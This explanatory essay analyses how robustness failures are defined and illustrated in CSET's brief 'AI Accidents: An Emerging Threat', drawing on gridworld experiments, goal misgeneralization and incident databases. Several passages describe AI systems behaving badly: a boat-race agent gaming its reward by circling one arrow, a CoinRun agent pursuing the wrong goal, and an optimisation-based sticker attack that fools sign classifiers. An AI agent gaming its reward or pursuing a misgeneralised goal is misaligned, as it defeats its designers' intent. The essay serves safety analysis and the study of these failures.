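# Robustness Failures in CSET's "AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat"

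## What is the report, and what does it mean by a robustness failure?

*AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat* (2021) is a policy brief for US policymakers by Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner about unintended harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. At the time, Arnold was a research fellow and Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre in Washington. They sort AI failures into three kinds, illustrate them with twelve fictional scenarios, list five conditions that make accidents more likely, and end with four recommendations to the federal government. Half of the scenarios involve robustness failures.

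An AI accident in this sense differs from misuse, such as an attack with a swarm of drones. Arnold and Toner took misuse seriously but thought accidents just as urgent. They argued that machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers extract patterns from data, had become very good at some tasks but was still fragile. Its systems lacked common sense, were easy to fool or corrupt, and failed in ways their makers had not predicted. Companies, governments and militaries were nonetheless preparing to put these systems into cars, power plants, hospitals and weapons, because the benefits were large, the risks were uncertain, and a competitor might move first.

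Fragile tools do limited damage while their users keep checking them. Arnold and Toner expected users to stop checking, because even sophisticated users come to trust a system implicitly when it performs very well on some tasks. They also didn't count on better technology to solve the problem in time. Airlines, stock exchanges and federal agencies still rely on COBOL, a programming language from 1960, and models from 2020 could likewise still be in use decades later. The comparison is good evidence that large institutions are slow to replace old software. But it understates the worry in one respect, because a machine learning model loses accuracy when the world stops resembling its training data, while an old payroll program stays correct until the payroll rules change.

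### Training, inputs and distributional shift

Engineers begin with a statistical model, essentially a formula with many adjustable numbers, that turns an input (such as a photograph or sensor reading) into an output (such as a label, forecast, or action). During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the numbers using many examples until the outputs fit the data, so nobody writes down the rule that the finished model follows.

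A useful model also has to work on inputs that were not in its training data. *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Robustness and Adversarial Examples*, a companion CSET paper, gives the example of a neural network that has learned to tell cats from dogs in black-and-white pictures. The network will probably work on colour pictures too, but it cannot label a fish correctly if no fish appeared in training.

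Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use. Even a subtle difference can do harm. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe speech recognisers that learned from clean recordings and then did very badly on noisy ones, often while assigning high confidence to their wrong answers. Misplaced confidence is a further danger because it can keep errors from being checked. For example, a confident wrong diagnosis may never reach a human reviewer.

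They write the training distribution as p₀ and the distribution in use as p\*. A distribution describes how often each kind of input turns up. Suppose that 95 per cent of a speech recogniser's training recordings are clean and 5 per cent noisy, and that it gets 95 per cent of clean speech and 60 per cent of noisy speech right. On a test with the same mix, it scores 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 93 per cent. In cars, where perhaps half the speech is noisy, the same model scores 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60, or about 78 per cent.

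Engineers who know both mixes can predict the drop in advance by weighting each test recording by p\*(x)/p₀(x), which is 10 for a noisy recording and about 0.53 for a clean one. Amodei and colleagues point out that the weighted estimate becomes very unstable when the two distributions are very different, and if the test set has no noisy recordings, there are none to weight. The method also assumes that only the mix of inputs changes, while the relation between each input and its right answer stays the same (statisticians call this covariate shift). Checking that assumption requires labelled data from the new setting, which engineers usually lack.

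So they want a robust model to often do well on p\*, and to detect when it is doing badly so that it can act cautiously or call for a person. The machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich gives a practical example of the second requirement in the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*. The vision component of a self-driving car should be able to signal high uncertainty, and the car should then slow down and take more pictures.

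### The definitions, and the debt to reliability engineering

Arnold and Toner define a failure of robustness as one in which "the system receives abnormal or unexpected inputs that cause it to malfunction." In a failure of specification, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

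"Abnormal or unexpected" has to mean unlike the training data rather than strange to a human observer, because, as CSET notes in the companion paper, people cannot always guess which inputs will be meaningfully different for a model. An ordinary photograph may count as abnormal if nothing like it was in the training set.

Arnold and Toner also frame robustness as the question of whether a system will still work as intended in unexpected or unfamiliar circumstances. They take the idea from reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps nuclear facilities and chemical plants safe through sensor failures and natural disasters. They think many of its principles can be applied to AI, but that AI also raises new difficulties. Tim Rudner and Toner describe a major one in the overview paper of CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* series (2021). Engineers can use control theory to validate an aircraft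 and guarantee an extremely low chance of failure, but machine learning offers no similar guarantee.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) later developed the comparison in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, documented evidence and an operational envelope, which is the set of conditions for which the claim holds. For an AI system, the envelope includes the intended users, the input distributions, expected drift and any adversarial conditions. In these terms, distributional shift takes a system outside its envelope or shows that nobody defined one. Pan and colleagues find that most of the older reliability methods still apply, but with changed meanings. For example, stress on a model is a perturbed input or changed data, rather than the heat or vibration that might stress a machine part. Retraining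 counts as a repair, after which the old test evidence may no longer hold.

Robustness in this tradition can also be measured. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a system's accuracy under disturbed conditions by its accuracy under normal ones and caps the result at 1. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent gives 0.75. The paper applies the measure to 15 language models acting as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Most of the models handled tool failures and reformatted data well, but many lost accuracy when the same instruction was worded differently, a change few people would call abnormal. The measurements exclude deliberate attacks, whereas Arnold and Toner's robustness failures include those caused by adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a system fail.

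The definition still has a gap. Lohn's *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) argues that celebrated image and speech systems fail orders of magnitude more often than the systems that regulators certify for critical uses, even on inputs drawn perfectly from the training distribution. (For scale, Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.) An error on a routine input is not a robustness failure under the 2021 definition, which requires an abnormal input, and it need not involve a wrong goal or poor monitoring either. Lohn also finds that performance declines gradually rather than collapsing past some boundary, which leaves operators without an obvious point at which to stop using the system.

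### Where the three categories come from

Some years before the brief appeared, Amodei and colleagues defined accidents in machine learning as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. They classified problems by where the process went wrong. A designer may specify the wrong objective, or the right objective may be impractical to check often. Even with the right objective, a system may act badly because it learned from too little or badly chosen data, or because its model could not represent what it needed to. They placed distributional shift in this last group, along with the risk that a system does damage by trying things out while it learns.

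A year later, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) at the AI laboratory DeepMind reduced the scheme to two classes in *AI Safety Gridworlds*: robustness problems and specification problems. They built a set of small test worlds for each. Arnold and Toner credit their three-part framework to the DeepMind safety team, Vishal Maini and Pedro Ortega, a co-author of that paper. The page for *Safe Machine Learning*, a 2019 workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), cites Ortega and colleagues (2018) for the same three categories. There, specification means defining the system's purpose, robustness means designing it to withstand perturbations, and assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling it before and during operation.

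The boundaries between the categories changed over time. Leike and colleagues class safe interruptibility, the problem of building an agent that neither seeks nor avoids being switched off, as a specification problem, while the ICLR organisers list it under assurance. The organisers also put sampling bias under specification, though a biased sample is one of the most common reasons that training data don't match the users.

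Rudner and Toner's overview for CSET brought the framework to a policy audience. It describes robustness as a guarantee that a system stays within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings. Arnold and Toner turned such goals into types of failure. These are easier to picture but slightly harder to apply, because a single accident can fall short of more than one goal. They say only that a failure "often" fits one of the three types.

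### One reward function or two

The version by Leike and colleagues includes an exact test for reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. At each step the agent takes an action a in a state s and receives the reward R(s, a). The researchers add a performance function, R\*, which scores the behaviour they actually want and which the agent never observes. A problem is one of robustness if R and R\* are identical, and one of specification if they differ.

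In their boat race example, the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. The researchers want it to complete laps, but it can collect the same reward by moving back and forth over a single arrow. R is then high, while R\*, which counts net progress around the track, stays near zero.

Their environment for distributional shift is a lava world, in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. The agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, so a crossing in ten steps earns 40. An episode lasts at most 100 steps. The agent trains on one map, and the researchers then test it on a new map where the bridge over the lava is one cell higher or lower. The definition of success is the same on both maps, and R still equals R\*.

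Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms of the time, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps. On the shifted map, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode, which lost them 100 points. A robust agent could have solved the task by watching for the lava and steering around it, or by learning a route that kept as far from the lava as possible. Training on many different maps would have made the problem much easier, but only because the new map would then have been similar to the training maps.

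The test matters for research priorities. An agent that becomes more robust collects more reward, so Leike and colleagues reason that robustness problems tend to correct themselves, whereas an agent has no incentive to repair a faulty reward. They therefore suggest that safety research should put specification first. Their reasoning is sound for an agent that keeps learning, but it gives little reassurance about a model that is fixed once deployed, because such a model can't learn from the reward it loses on the new map.

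Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rebuilt these worlds as text for language models and kept the same division. Without any training on the task, four models did well in the other three robustness worlds and badly in the lava world, where their average scores ranged from −6.5 down to −54.7, against a maximum of about 40. Smaller models learned to solve the lava world after training on it. These results are not comparable with those of 2017. The untrained models had never seen the original map, so the new map was not a change for them, and one of them failed because it miscounted columns in the text grid. Episodes were also half as long, the models were small or are now dated, and Çağatan and Zhao do not say whether the trained models were tested with the bridge moved.

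A more basic difficulty with using the test to classify real accidents is that someone has to know R\*. In a gridworld, the researchers write R\* themselves. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that elsewhere it exists only implicitly in what the designer wants, and that even the designer has no access to it. The makers of the speech recogniser, for example, trained it to be accurate on the recordings they had. If they wanted accurate transcription, the objective was right and the failure in cars is one of robustness. But one could also say that they wanted accuracy in cars and that "be accurate on these recordings" stated that wish poorly, which would make the same errors a specification failure.

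The class of problems where R equals R\* is also wider than the one Arnold and Toner define, because it includes anything that makes a correctly stated reward hard to earn, even without an abnormal input. For example, in one of the four robustness worlds the agent can drink whisky that makes most of its later moves random, and in another it must avoid water while still learning its way around.

The test does not cover assurance. Leike and colleagues left out interpretability, formal verification and scalable oversight because these were harder to express as gridworlds. Comparing R with R\* helps explain why a system behaved badly, but not whether an operator could have noticed and stopped it. That question arises whether or not the two functions match.

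## How do its six robustness examples go wrong, and do they belong together?

Arnold and Toner wrote their scenarios as fiction but based most of them on real incidents, which they cite in endnotes. The six robustness scenarios involve three mechanisms: conditions in use differ from those in training, something corrupts the data on the way to the system, or an enemy designs an input to deceive it. Arnold and Toner claim only that the incidents inspired the scenarios, and the resemblance is sometimes loose. Several of the incidents involved no machine learning.

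### Conditions missing from the training data

In the skin-cancer scenario, millions of Americans photograph marks on their skin with a phone app and use the result to decide whether to see a doctor. The developer trained and field-tested the app mainly on data from northern Europe, and it is much less accurate on dark skin. A few years later, researchers notice a sharp rise in late-stage skin cancer among Black patients, with thousands of additional diagnoses and hundreds of deaths. The field tests could not reveal the problem because they drew on the same population as the training data.

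The source was a 2018 article in *The Atlantic* about a risk rather than an accident. MobiHealthNews reported the same concern from two authors, who said that a large public archive of skin images came mainly from the United States, Europe and Australia, and that melanomas can look different on dark skin. They also said that melanoma is much more common among non-Hispanic white people, so the scenario's thousands of extra diagnoses look high, though the mechanism is plausible.

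In the bus scenario, a company called IntelliMotor programs its driverless taxis to slow down whenever their vision system detects, with high certainty, a human face close to the windscreen. On a test track, speeding taxis brake when engineers step in front of them. The company then updates its whole fleet just as buses in several cities start carrying advertisements with Bruce Springsteen's face. The taxis stop short whenever they come near a bus, which quickly causes thousands of collisions.

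The real event happened in the Chinese city of Ningbo. Tang (2018), in *AI Mistakes Bus-Side Ad for Famous CEO, Charges Her With Jaywalking*, reported that a facial recognition system mistook an advertisement on a passing bus for Dong Mingzhu, who chaired the appliance maker Gree Electric, crossing on a red light. According to Shen, in *Facial recognition camera catches top businesswoman "jaywalking"*, a public screen showed her picture with text saying she had broken the law. The police deleted the record and said they had upgraded the system. Nobody was hurt. Arnold and Toner also cite a 2020 Twitter post that is closer to their story, about a car that kept braking because it mistook something for a person.

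The most destructive scenario concerns missile defence. US Strategic Command's fictional system, Global Eye, can launch interceptors by itself when it detects an enemy missile with high certainty. Unusual atmospheric conditions over the Bering Strait create a glare on the horizon, which the system classifies as a series of launches, and it fires interceptors in response. Chinese radar picks up the interceptors, and commanders who believe they are under attack order a retaliatory strike.

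Arnold and Toner cite two incidents from the 1980s. In 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system registered sunlight on high clouds as American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Neither error came from machine learning. The Soviet error closely resembles Global Eye's misreading of glare, but it ended harmlessly because a person assessed the warning before any response. Global Eye has nobody in that role, which contributes to the disaster at least as much as the misread glare.

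### Corrupted data

A system can also fail in familiar conditions if its data are wrong. In *AI-driven blackouts, part 1*, a utility called Enercorp runs its power stations with OptiVolt, a program trained on years of energy-market records. OptiVolt predicts prices and profits minute by minute, starting plants when it forecasts a profit and shutting them down when it forecasts a loss. During routine debugging, an engineer at the regional grid operator accidentally puts simulated data showing a massive oversupply of electricity into a public feed that OptiVolt monitors. Within seconds, before anyone can correct the mistake, OptiVolt shuts down several major plants and the whole region loses power.

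For this scenario, Arnold and Toner cite the false missile alert in Hawaii in January 2018, when an emergency worker sent a real warning to the public during a drill. They also cite an article about Google's use of machine learning to shift its data centre operations. The Hawaii case shows how easily a test can affect a live system, but a person using ordinary software made that mistake.

"AI Accidents" cites no real event for its chemical plant example. In the example, a control system trained on millions of hours of operating data identifies when the operators can safely open the exhaust vents. A windstorm disrupts several sensors, but the display still reads "safe", and the operators leave the vents open. Meanwhile, managers elsewhere in the plant have begun an unscheduled production run for a customer. The run produces a cloud of lethal chlorine gas, which drifts towards the centre of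 Cleveland.

Both accidents could have happened without machine learning. A one-line program that shut a plant whenever the expected price fell below its running costs would have caused the same blackout, and a conventional controller wired to the same broken sensors could also have reported that the vents were safe. It isn't clear that OptiVolt malfunctioned, since shutting down plants is a reasonable response to a real glut. Engineers have long guarded against bad data with redundant sensors, plausibility checks and fail-safe defaults. After the blackout, Enercorp adds a plausibility check that discards obviously erroneous data.

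Machine learning could still make such faults worse. Anyone can work out which false readings would trigger a one-line rule, but not which would trigger a model that combines weather forecasts, economic trends and dozens of other inputs. Arnold and Toner say that even small problems with the data can completely throw off a modern system's results. The two studies they cite for this used adversarial inputs, which makes them good evidence about attacks but weak evidence about how often a random sensor fault of the same size would do damage.

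### Inputs designed to deceive

In the last of the six scenarios, the US Air Force uses a system called Elendil to identify enemy vehicles in drone footage. Insurgents steal its source code from a contractor and use it to design graphics that Elendil will reliably label "enemy" or "non-enemy". They paint the "non-enemy" graphics on the roofs of their own vehicles and the "enemy" graphics on several school buses. Air Force analysts, working in haste, order strikes on the buses and kill 140 children, while the insurgent leader's convoy escapes.

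The endnote cites a report on an object that image recognition software took for a rifle although it was a model turtle, and the best-known experiment on altered road signs. In that experiment, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, set out to make a stop sign look like a 45 mph speed limit to a neural network. Earlier attacks had mostly changed digital images, often too slightly for a camera to pick up. A sticker on a real sign has to work from many distances and angles, and a printer has to be able to reproduce its colours. The researchers therefore searched for the change δ that minimised

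λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[J(f(x + T(M·δ)), y\*)].

The mask M confines the change to sticker-shaped patches on the sign. The first term keeps the change small, and λ sets how much its size matters. NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The last term measures how far the network f is from giving the attacker's chosen label, y\* (here, Speed Limit 45), averaged over many images x of the sign. T shifts and turns the patches to match the sign in each image.

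Eykholt and colleagues tested the result on a network they had built, which recognised 17 kinds of American sign with 91 per cent accuracy. In the laboratory, the network labelled a real stop sign with black and white stickers as a speed-limit sign at all 15 combinations of distance and angle. They then mounted a smartphone on a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph and checked every tenth frame. The attack succeeded in 84.8 per cent of these frames, while the network labelled every frame of an unaltered sign correctly. They also tested a second network, trained largely on German signs. Stickers designed to make it report a speed limit of 80 worked in 80 per cent of laboratory images and 87.5 per cent of drive-by frames.

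Arnold and Toner overstate this when they describe it as tricking state-of-the-art vision systems into ignoring stop signs. The networks were small classifiers rather than the vision systems of actual cars, and they mislabelled the sign instead of overlooking it. The researchers also had full access to the networks and cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. When they later cropped less carefully, the first network gave the chosen label less often, about 70 per cent of the time, but it still mislabelled the sign about 90 per cent of the time.

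Attacks on real cars have since proved much less reliable. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the sticker method and other published attacks on four commercial car models without access to the cars' software. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, car and the substitute network used to design the attack, 28 had no effect and two worked every time, a success rate of under 7 per cent compared with an average of 52 per cent in the original papers. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) found, by moving a camera towards printed signs, that success varied across six networks and that conspicuous alterations worked better than subtle ones.

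Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the cars' software, which keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has driven past it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to prevent detection every time the software checks for one. If it checks ten times and each check is independent, a sticker that works on 90 per cent of checks hides the sign only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). A fake sign needs to be detected only once, so one that is detected on 10 per cent of checks would register 65 per cent of the time.

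These results make the theft in the Elendil scenario more important than it first appears. Without a copy of the system, the insurgents would have to design their graphics on a substitute and hope they also fooled the real one, which seldom happened with the cars. To repeat the stop-sign method, they would need the trained model's weights as well as the stolen source code, and the scenario is believable if they had both.

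It is unclear whether the bus strike counts as an accident. Arnold and Toner distinguish accidents from misuse, and although the Air Force did not intend the deaths, the insurgents did, and painted the buses so that the Air Force would strike them. Researchers and funders classify such attacks differently. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) groups adversarial events with extreme and unusual ones under robustness. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate* (2024) points out that a safety programme at the US National Science Foundation excludes work on securing systems against adversaries, while the military research agency DARPA has funded such work separately. In 2025 CSET itself classed attacks as intentional harm.

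It makes technical sense to study attacks alongside other robustness failures, because both arise from a model's unreliability on inputs unlike its training data. But the two need different tests. An engineer can use weather records to estimate how often a strange glare will appear over the Bering Strait, so an average error rate is useful. An attacker will keep redesigning the graphics until one works, so the only useful figure is the model's performance on the worst input the attacker can find and paint. The Elendil case is therefore a robustness failure, but not an accident under Arnold and Toner's definition.

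### Wrong input or wrong objective?

Two of the other scenarios might belong under specification. In their paper on specification for CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* series, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish what a designer wants (the ideal specification), what the designer writes down (the design specification) and what the system does in use (the revealed specification). IntelliMotor wanted its taxis to brake for people and wrote a rule that made them brake for faces. On this reading, the vision system correctly detected the face printed on the bus, and the engineers had chosen a bad rule. But Arnold and Toner say the taxis identified the printed face as a nearby pedestrian, which would be an error of perception. Their description is too brief to decide between these readings, and a real inquiry would have to find out what the software had computed.

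The skin-cancer app is easier to place. The ICLR workshop treats sampling bias as a specification problem, which would make the app a specification failure. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, instead treat unrepresentative training data as a cause of distributional shift. It helps to compare the app with Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which Rudner and Toner give as an example of misspecification. That tool learned to rate applicants highly if they resembled people Amazon had already hired, so it marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". More records of the same kind would not have helped, because the target was wrong. The app had the right target, telling cancer from harmless marks, but it lacked pictures of dark skin. More such pictures would probably have fixed it, so Arnold and Toner were right to call it a robustness failure.

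The two blackout scenarios illustrate the difference most clearly. In *AI-driven blackouts, part 2*, Enercorp has installed the improved OptiVolt2, and an unprecedented heat wave sharply raises electricity prices. The software rapidly raises and lowers production and shifts it between plants to exploit local price differences, and the company makes huge profits. But the algorithm doesn't account for wear and tear. In the fifth week, dozens of turbines fail and the power goes out again.

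In the data-feed blackout, suppose that a plant spends $40 to generate a megawatt-hour that sells for $60, so it should run. If simulated data lower the forecast price to $10, the program calculates a loss of $30 and shuts the plant down. Given the true price, the same program would keep it running. In the heat-wave blackout, suppose that a rapid change in output earns an extra $5,000 but does $8,000 of damage to a turbine. The program records a gain of $5,000 although the company has lost $3,000, and even perfectly accurate data would not change that. By Leike and colleagues' test, R and R\* match in the first case and differ in the second.

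The two accidents are less distinct than they look, however. An unprecedented heat wave is an abnormal input, so the second accident also meets Arnold and Toner's definition of a robustness failure. In ordinary weather the software would have had less reason to change output so rapidly, and the missing cost might have done little harm for years. The data-feed blackout also involved a flawed objective. Enercorp presumably did not want to cut off a whole region over a few seconds of bad price data, and a large cost for shutting down several plants at once might have prevented it.

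Arnold and Toner also do not account for goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which in training always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward was correct and the agent remained competent, but it had learned to go right rather than to fetch the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) class such behaviour as a specific kind of robustness failure, since it appears in new situations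 despite a correct specification. By Arnold and Toner's definition, however, it is a specification failure, because the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer intended. The distinction matters in practice because, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out, methods that make a system more capable in new conditions may only help it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

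### Several failures in one accident

Assurance overlaps with the other categories even more. All three of Arnold and Toner's assurance scenarios open with a malfunction that could be a robustness failure. On a foggy night off Florida, a tanker's vision system fails to warn of half-submerged debris, which tears open the hull, and carcinogenic chemicals spill out. The crew had begun to skip the usual watch because the system was so good. In New York, software that directs ambulances starts sending them to only a few hospitals in Queens when the date changes to 1 January, and patients die in the resulting traffic. The dispatchers notice but assume the software is right. In the third scenario, faulty wiring disturbs an airliner's heading indicator and the autopilot banks hard. A stabilisation feature weakens the pilots' corrections, and the plane crashes into a hotel, killing hundreds.

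Fog and debris, a new calendar year and a faulty instrument are all plausible abnormal inputs, although Arnold and Toner leave the causes of the tanker and ambulance malfunctions unexplained. The airliner and the chemical plant are especially hard to separate. In both, bad sensor data lead to a dangerous output. At the plant, the operators trust the display, while on the airliner the pilots try to intervene and fail. If anything, the plant's operators fit the usual picture of over-reliance on a machine better than the pilots do, yet the plant comes under robustness and the airliner under assurance. (The airliner story draws on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and Arnold and Toner acknowledge that the aircraft does not use machine learning.)

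The categories make more sense as layers of an accident than as competing causes. Failures of robustness and specification help explain why a system produced a harmful output, and failures of assurance help explain why nobody stopped it. In most of the six robustness scenarios, people would have a chance to prevent the harm at each layer, as the possible remedies below illustrate.

| Scenario | Better model or data | Better objective or rule | Better human control |
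|---|---|---|---|
| Skin-cancer app | Train on more images of dark skin | None obvious | Track missed cancers by skin tone |
| Face on a bus | Train on printed faces | Require signs of a body, not just a face | Try the update in a few taxis first |
| Phantom missiles | Train on unusual glare | Fire only if a separate sensor agrees | Have an officer approve each launch |
| Data-feed blackout | Reject implausible data | Add a cost for shutting several plants at once | Have an operator confirm large shutdowns |
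| Chemical plant | Detect failed sensors | Close the vents when readings are doubtful | Check the vents before any production run |
| Deceived targeting system | Train on deceptive graphics | None obvious | Have analysts identify each vehicle themselves |

Some remedies are better than others. Training on unusual glare helps only with the kinds of glare included in the training data, whereas an officer who must approve each launch could also catch false alarms that nobody foresaw. That protection disappears if the officer approves whatever the system recommends, as the analysts in the targeting scenario come close to doing. An investigator who filed each accident under a single heading would therefore miss some of the easiest ways to prevent the next one.

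## Has the warning about brittle deployed systems held up?

Arnold and Toner predicted that AI accidents would become far more common and destructive as the technology spread, unless governments acted. They expected many accidents like the ones in their scenarios in the coming years, though not those exact ones. The prediction is hard to refute because it has no numbers or dates, but later evidence bears on how often accidents happen and how bad they are.

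### The starting point in 2021

Four kinds of accident had already happened. Self-driving cars had crashed, and reports attributed several of the crashes to the software. Social media algorithms had promoted harmful content that contributed to violence. Police had arrested innocent people after false facial recognition matches. Many hospitals were using a racially biased algorithm to find high-risk patients, so patients of colour may have received worse care. Of these, only the crashes and the false matches look like robustness failures. The social media algorithms maximised engagement as designed, and the hospital algorithm had the wrong target, because it predicted the cost of patients' care instead of how ill they were.

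Arnold and Toner drew five risk factors for severe accidents from such cases and older disasters. Competitive pressure can lead organisations to deploy faulty systems or skimp on testing and operator training, as Boeing did when it hurried the 737 MAX to market to compete with an Airbus model. In a complex system, an error in one component can spread to others in ways that are hard to trace. Very fast systems can do damage before anyone notices a fault. Untrained users trust a system too much, and even trained users stop paying attention after long stretches of routine use. Finally, many machines running copies of one model share its flaws.

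Shared flaws are dangerous even if they don't raise the average number of accidents. A fleet of 10,000 driverless cars, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing on any given day, would average one crash per day. If the causes are independent, the crashes are spread out over time. If the cars instead share a flaw that some event triggers on one day in 10,000, they all crash on that day. An engineer who tested cars one at a time would see no difference between the two cases.

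### What incident records can show

Four years later, CSET went back to the evidence in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), which used the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of press reports that Arnold and Toner had also cited. CSET researchers had annotated more than 200 of its incidents, tracing the chain of events from the AI system's behaviour to the harm. Hoffmann found six recurring mechanisms. Three are intentional, in which people build systems to do harm, misuse systems built for something else, or attack AI systems. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but does damage in its setting. Starbucks, for example, used scheduling software that matched staffing to predicted customer traffic and left its workers with erratic hours and incomes.

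Because the annotated incidents were not a random sample, Hoffmann then classified 200 others drawn at random. AI failures contributed to 89 of them, more than any other mechanism. Allowing for sampling error, this implies that AI failures contributed to roughly 38 to 51 per cent of all incidents in the database. Another 48 incidents involved either harmful design or misuse, but the reports contained too little about the system to tell which.

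The count supports the view that malfunctions are a central problem, but it is weak evidence about robustness in particular, because Hoffmann's AI failures include ordinary errors, biased output and declining performance. In one case, Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. The algorithm handled diabetes and cerebral palsy wrongly, although neither is an unusual input for such a system, and this led to incorrect calculations for more than 19 per cent of the people in the programme.

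The oversight cases better fit the warning about users. A testing company used voice recognition to catch people who had sat an English test for someone else, and the software flagged 97 per cent of recordings as suspicious. Two staff members had to agree before the company invalidated a result, yet it invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled visas and began deportations.

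Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities. Hoffmann bases this on the many incidents involving simple, single-purpose systems rather than on a calculated correlation. These systems have been used for longer and in more places, so they could cause many accidents even if each use carried less risk. The conclusion still fits Arnold and Toner's expectation that limited models would keep doing harm long after better ones existed.

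The database has grown quickly. It held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, including 279 added that year, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, counted 1,505 in June 2026. But this growth is weak evidence that the accident rate is rising. If accidents double while use of AI quadruples, the archive grows faster even though each use has become safer. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told TIME that the rise partly reflects closer media attention, and that journalists cover only a fraction of what happens. Our World in Data likewise warns, in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, that the yearly totals are probably too low. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that runs its own monitor, notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share isn't an accident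 rate either, because news coverage is a poor measure of how much AI is used.

Editors' choices also affect which incidents a database includes. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 entries added between May and July 2026. Many came from Kosovo, because Atherton had decided to search the local press there and work backwards. Some of the events were years old. Of the 148 entries, 64 fall into groups for scams, political influence operations and sexual imagery, where the harm is usually deliberate, compared with 18 for robots, vehicles and other physical systems. Another collection would include a different mix of incidents. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title, they found 20 in one repository and 16 in the AI Incident Database, but only six appeared in both.

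The absolute number of AI accidents has very probably risen because far more people and organisations use AI, but these records don't show whether accidents per use have risen. Severity is just as hard to judge. One new entry, which resembles Arnold and Toner's scenario of air strikes on school buses, concerns a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, in which a "purportedly AI-enabled" targeting system was "reportedly implicated". If AI did contribute, this would be among the gravest accidents on record, but the wording leaves open whether the system made an error.

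### Skin cancer and darker skin

Controlled tests avoid some of these problems, and researchers have run many on software for diagnosing skin lesions. *Predictive Representativity* (2025) tests distributional shift directly by comparing the accuracy of skin-cancer models on a standard image collection, HAM10000, with their accuracy on a new set of images. Overall accuracy was about 72 per cent on both, so a developer who checked only that figure would have concluded that the models performed well on the new images. But their precision for malignant lesions, the share of "malignant" classifications that were correct, was substantially lower on darker skin. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that a model detects, was only slightly lower in most models.

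The app Arnold and Toner imagined missed cancers on dark skin, while these models mainly raised more false alarms. Part of the gap could also come from the mix of lesions. For example, a model might catch 80 per cent of cancers and correctly clear 80 per cent of harmless lesions. If 40 lesions in 100 are malignant, it raises 44 alarms and 32 of them are right, a precision of 73 per cent. If only 10 are malignant, it raises 26 alarms and 8 of them are right, a precision of 31 per cent, though the model is no worse at telling malignant lesions from harmless ones.

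Consumer apps for diagnosing skin conditions do badly on every skin tone. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* reports a test of four apps, including ChatGPT, on 34 images from each of three skin-tone groups. The apps named the right condition 25.0 per cent of the time on light skin, 22.1 per cent on medium skin and 18.4 per cent on dark skin. The gap between light and dark skin is nine answers out of 136, which could easily be chance. More seriously, the apps recognised only 46.6 per cent of malignant lesions as malignant. That figure did not differ significantly between groups, so a mismatch between users and training data does not explain the failure.

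Larger tests do find a gap between lighter and darker skin. A 2025 study by Patel Housley and colleagues, summarised in *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, gave ChatGPT-4o 324 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The model's sensitivity, specificity and accuracy for melanoma were significantly lower on darker skin. ChatGPT-4o is now old, but its training was far broader than that of any specialised skin app, and that breadth alone did not remove the disparity.

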